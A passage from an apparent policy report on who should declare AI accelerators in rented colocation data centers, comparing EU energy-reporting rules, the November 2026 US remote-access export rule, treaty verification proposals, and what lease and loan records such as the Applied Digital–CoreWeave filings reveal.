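Dietrich argues that operators and tenants share responsibility for compliance, and he thinks some tenants mistakenly believe it is the operator's job alone. In practice he is right, because an operator cannot report on servers it knows nothing about. But the text of the regulation supports the tenants' view, because it makes the operator the reporting party and gives customers no duty to help. An operator without a suitable contract clause therefore has little leverage over a tenant who refuses.

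The regulation requires governments and the Commission to keep each site's figures confidential, and the public sees only national and EU totals. The consultants had to sign a confidentiality declaration before they received the data, which was anonymized and gave no location more precise than the country. But the Netherlands passed a law requiring publication and posted all of the 2024 reporting forms. Operators fear that other countries will do the same.

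The Dutch reports were also less complete than most. Only 54 of the 85 sites (64%) gave both total and IT energy use, compared with 95% in Germany. Fear of publication may be one reason, but the misunderstandings among Dutch enterprise operators could also have left reports incomplete.

Equinix required its tenants to supply the server and storage figures, but Dietrich found errors in its instructions. Equinix asked for servers' performance per watt when the regulation requires performance, and for the capacity of drives inside servers when the regulation requires the capacity of dedicated storage equipment. Another operator told Dietrich that it was thinking of writing to all its tenants to request the data and hoping that nobody would reply, a remark he took as a sign of frustration.

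### Making the equipment operator report

Dietrich proposes moving the duty to report server and storage capacity from the landlord to whoever operates the IT equipment. The equipment operator would report directly to the national or EU database, using an anonymous identifier and dividing its figures by data center, each of which would also have an identifier. The landlord would report only on the building. National authorities would have to keep the data confidential. Companies with very little equipment would be exempt, and Dietrich suggests a threshold between 100 and 250 kilowatts.

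For AI hardware, that is a low threshold. At 1.74 kilowatts per accelerator, 100 kilowatts is enough for about 57 accelerators and 250 kilowatts for about 144. Bramble would have to report under either threshold. Whoever writes the rule would need to specify whether the threshold applies to a company's total or to each site. If it applied to each site, a tenant could put 90 kilowatts in each of ten buildings and report nothing.

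The proposal avoids the contract problem because Fenwick would not need Bramble's permission to report Bramble's data. It would not necessarily persuade the hyperscale companies to report, since they had already refused to report to the database themselves. But an authority could then penalize the company withholding the data. If the duty to report falls on the landlord, the landlord risks the penalty instead.

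A scheme for declaring AI hardware would need three changes to Dietrich's design. The authority would have to know who was behind each identifier. The equipment operator would have to report accelerators by type and number, because the current server indicator barely reflects them. The operator would also have to report power demand in kilowatts, so that the authority could add up the tenants' figures for a building and compare the sum with the landlord's. If Fenwick reported 8.7 megawatts and its tenants together reported 3, the authority would know that a report was missing or wrong. It could not check figures for server performance or petabytes of storage against a power meter reading.

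Dietrich's proposal covers only equipment capacity, so Quillon's use of the machines would still go unreported.

### Germany's higher reporting rate

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 already required reports from data centers of 300 kilowatts or more, a lower threshold than the EU's, according to the European Commission's assessment. This helps explain why 57 of the 101 reporting sites in the EU between 100 and 500 kilowatts were German.

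Dietrich counted six countries with national laws implementing the scheme in early 2025, and only the German and Dutch laws penalized noncompliance. Germany's reporting rate was 73% and the Netherlands' was 44%, so penalties alone do not explain Germany's higher rate. Punctuality does not explain it either, because Germany also missed the original deadline for submitting its data.

The German law also makes operators depend on their tenants by limiting power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A perfect score is 1. In the first EU round, colocation sites averaged 1.43, enterprise sites 1.31 and co-hosting sites 1.24. The consultants suggest that colocation sites score worse partly because operators cannot control how fully tenants use their machines, and because they often have to cool the whole building to suit the most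 demanding customer. Dietrich adds that operators can meet such limits only if tenants change how they run their equipment. An operator may therefore need its tenants' cooperation to comply, even when its own meters supply all the data.

### The 2026 revision

The European Commission's draft of March 2026 kept the reporting duty on the data center operator. It would make one of the colocation concessions permanent. An operator unable to gather server and storage data for the whole site could keep reporting for part of it and estimating the floor area covered, which the 2024 version allowed only in the first two rounds. Like that version, the draft says operators may collect data from customers anonymously but does not require customers to supply it.

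The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) delete the four data traffic indicators, which some parts of the industry had found difficult to report. They leave the server and storage capacity indicators unchanged, so the revised scheme would still collect almost no information about accelerators. They also replace each site's municipality code with a code for a larger region, which may be precise enough for energy statistics but would make a building harder for an inspector to find.

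Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objects that the draft does not address the efficiency of IT infrastructure. The draft leaves that to a review due by March 2029, which would consider new indicators for the energy performance of IT equipment and certification or auditing of the reported data. Until then, the main safeguards would be automatic plausibility checks in the database and any checks national authorities choose to make.

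The Commission adopted the revised regulation in September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object. Mondaq's *Data Centres* identifies new indicators for nuclear energy as the main change from the draft, which suggests the colocation provisions remain. The database will then issue a public label for each reporting data center, the first by 15 August 2027. In the draft, the label gives the operator's name, the site's size category and its efficiency classes, but no information about tenants or their servers.

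Figures not shown on the label, including each site's total electricity consumption, will stay confidential under the adopted text, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek technology press report.

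## Which party laws and proposals would make declare

The EU made the facility operator responsible for reporting, and Dietrich would move part of that duty to the equipment operator. A rule on AI hardware could instead require reports from the company that owns the machines or the company that sold the chips, or require the facility operator and the tenant to report together.

### Five candidates compared

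A good declaring party knows the facts, is within the authority's reach and has little to gain by lying. The number of declaring parties also matters, because the authority has to find them all and follow up with those that do not file.

| Declaring party | What it knows | Whether the state can reach it | What it gains by lying | How many there would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility operator | Address, tenants' names, power; often not the machines | Easily, because the building cannot move | It keeps a tenant that wants secrecy | One per building |
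| Equipment owner | What it bought and to whom it leased it | Not always; it may be a finance company abroad | Little, unless it also runs the machines | One or more per building |
| Equipment operator | Type, number and direct customers | Usually, through its machines and local contracts | It keeps the income from a forbidden customer | Often one in a wholesale building, 20 or more in a retail one |
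| Chip seller | Type, number and first buyer | Only where it does business | It keeps a sale | Few manufacturers, many resellers |
| Facility operator and tenant jointly | Most items, though not always the end use | Usually both | Both keep their income if they collude | Two or more per building |

The facility operator earns the same rent whatever the machines do, so it has no direct reason to lie about them. But it depends on its tenants, especially in a wholesale building, where one tenant may pay all the rent and may have thousands of accelerators. Dietrich describes hyperscale companies telling landlords not to report, which shows that tenants use this leverage.

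A leasing company such as Larkspur wants accurate records of its machines because they are its security for payment. It has less reason to track what they do, and it may have no office in the country where they run. An owner that runs its own machines knows much more, but it is then also the equipment operator.

The equipment operator knows the most and has the strongest motive to lie. If Bramble rents accelerators to a customer that the law forbids it to serve, it profits from the rental and also files the declaration. The authority therefore needs another party's record as well. There are many equipment operators, but a threshold based on accelerators would exempt most of the 20 tenants in a typical retail building.

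The chip seller can say exactly what it sold. That information goes out of date when the buyer resells or moves the chips, unless a registry tracks every later transfer. The seller is also often in a different country from the data center, so the government with jurisdiction over the data center may have none over the seller.

A joint duty could take two forms. The facility operator and the tenant could sign one document, but then each might rely on the other, and a single false figure would serve as both parties' declaration. Or each could file separately about the same hall, which is more useful because the authority could compare the two filings. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act already gives different duties to those who run data centers and those who run the computers in them. The rule should name the equipment operator as the party that must file the tenant's half, because the company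 that leased the hall may not run the machines.

### Who declares under a treaty

A treaty binds states, so a government normally makes the declarations to an international body. Nuclear safeguards have worked this way for decades. Under the standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1972, each state must run a national system to account for its nuclear material. The companies that operate reactors, fuel plants and storage sites measure the material and keep records. A national authority collects their figures and sends them to the IAEA as the state's report. The authority must report changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. IAEA inspectors then compare the state's report with the operator's records, and both with the material on site.

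Under nuclear safeguards, the state is responsible to the IAEA for the report, while domestic law decides which company supplies the figures. In the EU, operators report to the European Commission, which reports to the IAEA. A treaty on AI hardware could likewise require each state to declare its accelerators and let it choose whether to ask landlords or tenants for the figures. The treaty would still need to specify what the declaration contains, because a state that asked its landlords only for megawatts could not supply a count of accelerators by type.

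Colocation fits this model awkwardly. A nuclear plant's operator can account for all the material in the plant, whoever owns it, because the operator's staff handle and measure it. In a rented data center, the tenant's staff do the equivalent work, so Bramble, the tenant, is more like the plant's operator than Fenwick, which runs the data center.

A government may also want to hide its own project, and it can withhold what companies honestly report to it. Inspectors guard against this by checking the operators' records directly. For AI hardware, they would need access to the equipment operator's records as well as the landlord's.

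### Who "possesses" a cluster

The United States came close to a general declaration rule in October 2023. In his executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster. The reports had to state that the cluster existed, where it was and how much total computing power it had. Until the department set its own definition, the duty covered machines in a single data center, linked by a fast network, whose theoretical maximum speed reached 10^20 operations per second for training AI. That is about 100,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations, or about 50,000 counting 8-bit operations.

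If the cluster had been large enough, Bramble would have possessed it and Larkspur would have acquired it. Fenwick's position is less clear. The order did not define possession, which in ordinary legal usage means physical control of a thing and the intention to control it. A wholesale landlord that has leased out a hall and may enter only on limited terms has given up most of that control. A retail operator like Cologix, which may enter a customer's space at any time, has more control, but it does not hold the servers for its own purposes. A court would probably have found that neither possessed the tenant's computers.

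The question was less pressing at that threshold because such a large cluster would usually fill a whole site and have one obvious operator. If another rule copied the wording but lowered the threshold to a few hundred accelerators, the question would come up in ordinary colocation halls. The drafters could avoid the dispute by naming each role and what it must report.

For rented computing, the same order told the Commerce Department to propose a separate rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The cloud company would report because it rents out the computing and is the party that knows the customer. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on large models and clusters, but it had issued no final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

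### What export officials told hosts before November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, long treated rented computing as outside its rules. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company that sells computing capacity ships nothing to the user.

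In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The example in section 744.23, which contains this control, is a Chinese cloud or data server provider located elsewhere. It does not mention a non-Chinese company that rents computing to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies therefore appeared free to rent chips they could not buy, and data centers in neighboring countries grew to serve them.

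In May 2025, BIS warned that a license might be necessary if chips would train AI models for companies from China or other embargoed countries, and if the parties knew that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This guidance was narrower than a general ban on such rentals. It also applied to providers that already had the chips, because a change of use or user can count as a transfer. BIS listed "data center providers" as an example of companies that sell infrastructure as a service, so the guidance did not distinguish a landlord from a company that rents out servers. BIS also told sellers to be suspicious when a data center could not confirm that it had the power, cooling and space for the hardware. A landlord could confirm this without knowing anything about its tenant's customers.

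Two documents from 2026 are also relevant to hosts. A January rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) makes licenses conditional on the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the chips, screening its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the export rules to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing advanced computing items. This reassurance also mattered to companies like Fenwick, because storing and servicing are closer to a landlord's work than renting out computing is.

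### The November 2026 US rule

"Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using computers in third countries. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips and servers if the supplier knows they are for a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP.

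Those are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. They are called "restricted companies" below.

Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Twelve million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

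The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750 H100s or H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports an older White House estimate that equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips. At that ratio, 12 million TPP is about 758 chips, close to TechCrunch's figure. The number falls as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

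An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Applying Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.74 for the rest of the equipment gives 758 H100s an IT load of about 0.9 megawatts. That is below the one-megawatt threshold Digital Realty uses to separate smaller leases from larger ones.

The threshold counts only the computing that restricted companies can use. If Bramble's 5,000 accelerators were H100s, they would have a combined TPP of about 79 million. Bramble could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a license under this section, as long as no other restricted company had access to the rest. At 700 watts each, with the same multiplier, the 5,000 H100s would draw about 6.1 megawatts whether the Chinese company rented 700 of them or 1,000. Fenwick therefore could not tell from its meter whether Bramble had crossed the threshold.

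Splitting the work across buildings does not avoid the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", sites that share resources and balance work over a network as a unified whole. Only someone who administers the machines can tell whether two sites work that way. Two colocation operators in different cities may not know they share a tenant.

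#### Looking through the customer

The supplier has to look beyond the company that signs the rental contract. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble covers a customer from an unrestricted country if the customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides that company with models.

Suppose Quillon, a Canadian company, uses Bramble's accelerators to train a model for a firm in Shanghai. Quillon's ownership raises no concern, and Bramble's billing records show an ordinary Canadian customer, but the hardware may still need a license because of Quillon's client. The duty therefore covers information that the equipment operator normally doesn't have. Bramble would have to ask Quillon about its clients, and Quillon may regard that information as confidential.

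Under Note 3 to the section, parties are to obtain information about how the foreign data center checks its customers. The checks should cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight says that if the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter will be presumed to have known of a forbidden use.

National Law Review (2026) describes the same provision more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before it proceeds. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) combines the two readings, so that the exporter is presumed to know unless it resolves the warning sign. On any of these readings, ignorance does not protect the exporter, so a data center that has never asked about its customers is as much of a problem for it as one that refuses to answer.

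The EU scheme is much more lenient than BIS toward an operator that lacks data, because it lets the operator report on only part of the site. BIS can be stricter because an operator that wants new chips from a seller has to answer questions. A landlord that buys no chips has less at stake, although its tenants may pass the questions on to it.

#### When the use changes later

A data center can buy chips for permitted customers and later switch to other customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS treats a change to a forbidden use as a transfer within the country, which needs authorization even if no machine moves. If Quillon's two-year rental ended and Bramble rented 1,000 H100s to a restricted company, that company would have access to about 15.8 million TPP, and someone would need a license.

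Suppliers that ship covered items without a license must notify the recipient. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that the notice must explain the 12 million threshold and state that the entity using or transferring the items for restricted access must get the license. In the invented chain, the seller would notify Larkspur, which bought the accelerators. The notice would help only if Larkspur told Bramble, and Fenwick would not ordinarily receive it.

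Data centers that provided this much access before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license. Those that miss the deadline would "face future export restrictions", in wording quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a license would lift.

#### How much the authorities would learn

Section 744.24 is a licensing rule, so it would not give BIS a list of all accelerators. A data center with 100,000 of them and no restricted customers has nothing to license under it. The rule does create two smaller reporting duties, both for suppliers:

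- A license is also necessary to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly. National Law Review lists the contents, which include the parties and their parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, the quantity and the TPP.
- Computing used only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, is exempt from section 744.24. Katten say that the supplier must report the customer, the TPP it receives and the checks performed.

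The monthly reports are close to the declaration of type, number and ownership described earlier. But they record shipments, and the rule does not appear to require a new report if the recipient later moves the servers to another hall.

### Whether the US rule covers a colocation landlord

Lawyers describe the duty differently, and whether it falls on a landlord depends on which description is right. WilmerHale's is the broadest. It places the duty on anyone "in possession of, or responsible for," the hardware, including a company that runs the data center but did not import the chips. National Law Review places it on the owner, operator or other party making the transfer. Jones Day places it on the entity that uses or transfers the items for restricted access.

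Fenwick makes no transfer when Bramble takes on a new customer, and it neither uses the accelerators nor gives anyone access to them. Under the two narrower descriptions, Bramble needs the license. Under WilmerHale's description, Fenwick would still have a good argument that it is responsible for the building and Bramble for the hardware. A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling therefore probably does not have to apply. But "data center operator" is the usual name for such a landlord, and BIS has used similar terms for companies that rent out servers. A cautious landlord would ask BIS, or raise the point in the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

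Operators that do more for their tenants are in a weaker position. Where Equinix's staff install, monitor and maintain Nvidia systems for customers, Equinix, unlike Fenwick, has a practical responsibility for the hardware. CoreWeave, which may house other companies' computers in the halls it leases, could be the landlord for one rack and the computing provider for the next.

A landlord can also be liable without needing a license of its own. A general prohibition in the export regulations bars anyone from storing or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Fenwick would be at risk if it carried on as before after learning that Bramble was serving a restricted company without a license. This prohibition helps explain BIS's May 2026 reassurance about storage and servicing. The reassurance concerned only the effects of that guidance,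 so a landlord could not safely treat it as permission under the November rule.

It is also unclear whether "data center" means a building or a business. Suppose two neoclouds rent halls from Fenwick, and each gives restricted companies access to 7 million TPP, about 440 H100s. The building's total exceeds the threshold, though neither business does alone. WilmerHale describes the calculation as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a single data center, which could include access through every tenant in the building. Katten advises clients to track the computing allotted to each customer group, which would be easier for a neocloud. If the building is the unit, only the landlord knows that both tenants are there, but it doesn't know who their customers are.

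The rule may also change. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its powers to remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

BIS also claims that the 2023 wording "for an entity" already covered a data center if a restricted company was its exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the computing. It advises companies that violated that requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. If a court found that BIS could not regulate the sale of computing, a duty on a landlord that sells no computing would be even harder to justify.

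### What verification researchers assume about reporting

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) gives the main role to compute providers, the companies that rent out access to computing. It proposes that they secure the systems, keep records for the authorities, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules. A provider knows how many accelerators each customer rents, and for how long, because it bills for them, and it can report those figures without reading the customer's data.

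In a colocation building, the compute provider is the equipment operator, so Bramble would keep the records. But a developer that installs its own accelerators in Fenwick's hall doesn't rent computing from anyone, so it has no compute provider. A rule for compute providers would miss the developer's cluster, however large, unless it also covered companies that run accelerators for themselves.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on catching a state that has not declared everything. Some of its methods, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, need no cooperation from the data center. For these, it matters less who makes the declaration. Other methods depend on inspectors getting in, and inspectors need to know whose permission and records to ask for. In a rented hall, the landlord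 can let inspectors into the building, but the tenant holds the passwords and may hold the only key to the cage.

Baker and colleagues also describe verification as one state checking another. They want several independent layers of verification, so that a deception would have to defeat all of them. Devices on or near the chips could replace some of what a tenant would otherwise have to report. Someone must still install and maintain these devices, and the landlord normally has no right to attach anything to a tenant's servers.

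Two reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race toward superhuman AI, also make the state responsible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart examine how countries could check one another's computing and its use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft treaty that would require states to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in declared facilities under international monitoring. How a government finds the clusters in rented data center space within its borders is largely left to domestic law, as it is under nuclear safeguards.

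Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which draw a little over 10 kilowatts each and could stand in neighboring racks of an ordinary retail colocation hall. With a threshold that low, a government would have to question nearly every colocation operator in the country rather than a short list of large sites.

### Keeping AI computing in separate buildings

The draft treaty also proposes that states avoid housing AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. The chips could still share a facility with the ordinary processors, storage and network switches they need.

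The landlord would be a much better source if the law required AI hardware to be kept in separate buildings. If a building held only AI hardware and its supporting equipment, Fenwick's reading of 8.7 megawatts would give a fair estimate of the number of accelerators once someone had declared their type. Inspectors could walk through without exposing a bank's servers, and an accelerator found anywhere else would be evidence of a violation.

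The cost would fall mostly on retail colocation. A company with two accelerator servers and ten racks of databases in one cage would have to rent space in a second building, move the accelerators there and pay for a fast link between the buildings. It might also have to redesign software that needs low latency. The landlord would lose part of its rent and might be left with dense power and liquid cooling that its remaining tenants do not need. Hyperscale companies that run AI for the public beside the databases and websites that use it would face the same problem on a larger scale. The separate AI buildings would also be easier targets for spies and saboteurs.

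A higher threshold would spare most small tenants. Separate halls with separate meters would be cheaper than separate buildings and would keep most of the value of the power reading. They would help inspectors less, because inspectors would have to check that no cables or unrecorded machines linked the halls. Separation would change little for new wholesale buildings designed around accelerators, like the one CoreWeave leases from Applied Digital.

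### Confidentiality and liability

Operators have good reason to resist becoming the declaring party, because some tenants want to keep their locations secret and may move to a competitor if the operator names them. A binding law would partly address this objection, since confidentiality clauses in colocation contracts allow legally required disclosures and competitors in the same country would have to disclose too. Tenants could still move to a country without such a law.

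It also doesn't protect the information after the authority receives it. The Dutch government published reporting forms from a scheme whose EU rules promised confidentiality, so an official promise may not reassure anyone. Reporting directly to the authority, as Dietrich proposes, would at least keep the equipment operator's figures from the landlord, and the law could add criminal penalties for leaks.

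Liability is the harder objection. Fenwick does not want to sign for a number it cannot check, especially if a false declaration is an offense. The obvious reply is to make each party liable only for what it knows or could learn by reasonable inquiry. Fenwick would be liable for the address, the power and the tenant's name, and Bramble for the accelerators. Fenwick would be liable for passing on Bramble's figure only if it had reason to doubt it.

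An operator might still prefer not to ask, because one that asks no questions in the ordinary course of business usually knows less and so runs less risk of having to act on what it learns. American export rules limit this advantage. Under them, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, and the authorities may infer knowledge from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A declaration rule can remove the advantage by making the question compulsory and protecting an operator that promptly reports a suspicious answer.

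Operators could write the necessary powers into their contracts. Katten recommends that companies have customers state how they will use the computing, forbid restricted use and resale, and reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate. These terms suit Bramble's contract with Quillon. In Fenwick's contract with Bramble, the right to audit would be less useful, because Fenwick's staff may be unable to interpret Bramble's customer records and Bramble would not want its landlord to read them. Terminating a tenant that fills the whole building could cost Fenwick all its rent, so Fenwick might hesitate to do it even with good grounds.

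## What lease and financing records show

An authority can check a declaration against records that companies made for other reasons. For a rented data center, these include the lease, in which both landlord and tenant have a financial stake. If the tenant borrowed to buy its machines, they also include the loan records, because the lender has probably asked about the machines and the customers whose payments will cover the debt.

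### What a lease contains

Applied Digital's lease of Building 4 at Ellendale, North Dakota, to CoreWeave opens with a numbered summary that covers most of what an authority would want from a landlord:

- **Parties.** The landlord is APLD ELN-02 C LLC, an Applied Digital company. The tenant is CoreWeave, Inc.
- **Guarantor.** Applied Digital guarantees the landlord's side. CoreWeave, Inc. is a parent company and signs for itself.
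- **Premises and power.** There are six halls of about 40,467 square feet, each with 25,000 kilowatts, so the building has 150 megawatts in all.
- **Dates.** The parties signed on 28 August 2025. Each hall has its own start date and term, and CoreWeave can extend the lease three times by five years.

CoreWeave pays rent per kilowatt reserved, so both it and the landlord have a reason to get the power figure right. The lease summary does not list the number of machines. In the lease, "Tenant's Personal Property" covers everything CoreWeave brings in, including equipment a third party owns.

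Whether a landlord learns about other occupants depends on the kind of contract they sign with the tenant. For a sublease, CoreWeave must normally ask its landlord, Applied Digital, for consent and supply the subtenant's name, address and financial statements, along with the main terms of the sublease. Applied Digital can also ask who owns the subtenant. But CoreWeave needs no consent for its own colocation agreements, and the clause that allows them does not require it to identify the customers.

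Some landlords ask for more. In May 2025 the Texas Tech University System, a state agency, leased land to a company called Fermi SPE. The contents list of the lease, Law Insider's *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025), includes exhibits on permitted subtenants for the first phase, restricted uses and sublease requirements. An authority could start with the permitted subtenants, though they may not have moved in.

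### Who holds the records

| Record | What it adds | Who holds it | How an authority could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | Text or summary of large leases and loans, with gaps | Securities regulator | Online, without asking anyone |
| Full lease | Megawatts, dates, guarantor, permitted use | Landlord and tenant | Legal demand to either |
| Memorandum of lease | Parties and property, usually the term | Local land registry | Public search, if someone recorded it |
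| Loan file | Equipment bought, customer contracts | Lenders and their agents | Legal demand |
| Notice of a lender's claim | Borrower, lender, collateral in general terms | State registry in the US | Public search by borrower's name |
| Company register | Legal existence, address or agent, sometimes owners | State or national registry | Partly public |

The public copy of the Building 4 lease omits the rent, term length, target start dates and confidentiality clause. American rules let a company remove details that are immaterial and that it treats as private. Applied Digital also left out the schedules but promised to give them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on request. To get the schedules, another agency would need the SEC's cooperation or its own power to demand them.

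Land records are less dependable. Under the Building 4 lease, either party may record a short memorandum, but neither has to. The lease also states that CoreWeave's colocation agreements grant no leasehold interest, so a search of the land records would probably not reveal those customers.

The loan file is likely to be the most informative record and the hardest to see. In a delayed draw loan, the lender pays out in stages as the borrower spends. Before each payment, the lender would normally want invoices or an equipment list, which would show the type and number of accelerators. The public notice of the lender's claim may describe the same machines only as "all assets".

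### Why some leases are public and most are not

A company listed in the United States generally has four business days to report a major contract that is outside its ordinary business or on which its business substantially depends. A 150-megawatt lease qualifies for a landlord the size of Applied Digital, which filed the text of the Building 4 lease within a week of signing.

The same lease might not count as major for a much larger company. Equinix has no reason to file a contract for two racks, and a privately owned operator usually files nothing with the SEC. Public records are therefore best for large leases from listed American landlords, especially small landlords with a few big tenants, and worst for retail colocation and private operators. Outside the United States, many listed companies announce large contracts without publishing the text.

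How far an outsider can follow a chain also depends on the tenant. If the tenant is publicly listed too, it has to report its own large loans and customers.

### Lake Mariner: TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google

TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that also rents out data center space, runs the Lake Mariner campus in western New York. On 14 August 2025 it announced two ten-year agreements with Fluidstack, a neocloud, for more than 200 megawatts of IT load. Four days later it announced that Fluidstack had taken up an option on 160 megawatts more, in a building due to open in the second half of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf, Fluidstack Expand AI Campus to 360 MW with Google’s $3.2B Backing* (2025). Cooley, Fluidstack's law firm, values the three leases at about $6.7 billion over ten years in *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025).

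Google guarantees $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack owes under the leases, a little under half the total. TeraWulf's law firm, Paul, Weiss, writes in *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack* that the guarantee supports borrowing for the project. In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf.

Google may use the machines, but its guarantee shows only that it has a financial interest in the project. The records don't identify any user beyond Fluidstack, which was privately held when it signed and had no duty to publish its customer contracts. Cooley describes the space as a place for Fluidstack to deploy GPUs, so the general type of hardware is public, but the number of GPUs and their final user are not.

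In a second deal, TeraWulf and Fluidstack are to develop 168 megawatts at Abernathy, Texas, through a joint venture with a 25-year hosting commitment and a $1.3 billion guarantee from Google, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*. If the venture is the landlord, Fluidstack would be on both sides of the lease, and the venture's declaration would be weaker evidence about Fluidstack's machines than one from an unrelated landlord.

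### Ellendale: Applied Digital and CoreWeave

The chain at Ellendale can be traced further because Applied Digital and CoreWeave are both publicly listed. In June 2025, Applied Digital (2025) announced two leases to CoreWeave of about 15 years each, for 250 megawatts of IT load and about $7 billion in revenue. A lease for Building 4 followed in August. Seven months later, the tenant of two of the three buildings changed.

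| Building | IT load | Tenant in 2025 | Tenant after 30 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 megawatts in four halls | CoreWeave, Inc. | CoreWeave, Inc. for two halls, a subsidiary for the other two |
| 3 | 150 megawatts | CoreWeave, Inc. | The subsidiary |
| 4 | 150 megawatts in six halls | CoreWeave, Inc. | CoreWeave, Inc. |

The subsidiary is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, LLC, called "Company VIII" below. On the day it took over the space, it signed an $8.5 billion loan agreement. CoreWeave (2026) lists the Japanese bank MUFG as the loan's administrative agent and a U.S. Bank company as its collateral agent. An authority that wanted the loan file could ask these agents instead of every lender.

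CoreWeave made the change to borrow more cheaply. Applied Digital reports that the new debt is rated A3, while CoreWeave itself is rated BB, which is below investment grade. CoreWeave, Inc. no longer owes anything as tenant under the Building 3 lease, but it gave Applied Digital a "springing" guaranty for the subsidiary's obligations in both buildings. The guaranty takes effect only if certain events occur, such as a default or insolvency.

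One event that triggers the guaranty for Building 2 is the end of a colocation agreement between Company VIII and "its Colocation Customer", or a change to it that seriously harms the landlord. CoreWeave must then notify Applied Digital and send copies of the relevant agreements. The public version of the Building 4 lease does not give the landlord a right to this information about the customer, and the financing gives it only when the landlord's rent is at risk.

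The guaranty does not name this customer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion back the loan. A CoreWeave filing summarized by Boardroom Alpha names Meta as the customer for an order worth about $21 billion through 2032. Meta is thus a plausible end customer at Ellendale, but two gaps remain:

- The loan covers more than one site. Proximo's *CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC*, an entry in a database of financing deals, links it to data centers at Dalton and Chester as well as Buildings 2 and 3. Meta's contracts could use any of them.
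- The "Colocation Customer" may not be Meta. If the term means the same as in the Building 4 lease, the customer has its own equipment in the hall and could be Meta, another CoreWeave company or someone else.

An outsider can identify the buildings, their power capacity, the tenant and the lenders, and can make a good guess about the user, but the filings do not give the number or model of the accelerators.

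Even the tenant is easy to misidentify from lease records. Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease Building 2* (2025) is still on the SEC's website and names CoreWeave, Inc. as tenant. Applied Digital's March filing describes a new lease for half of Building 2 but doesn't attach it, although the company did file the *Assignment, Assumption and Consent* (2026) for Building 3. An authority that relied only on the 2025 lease would identify the wrong tenant for two halls.

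### When the lease and the title point to different companies

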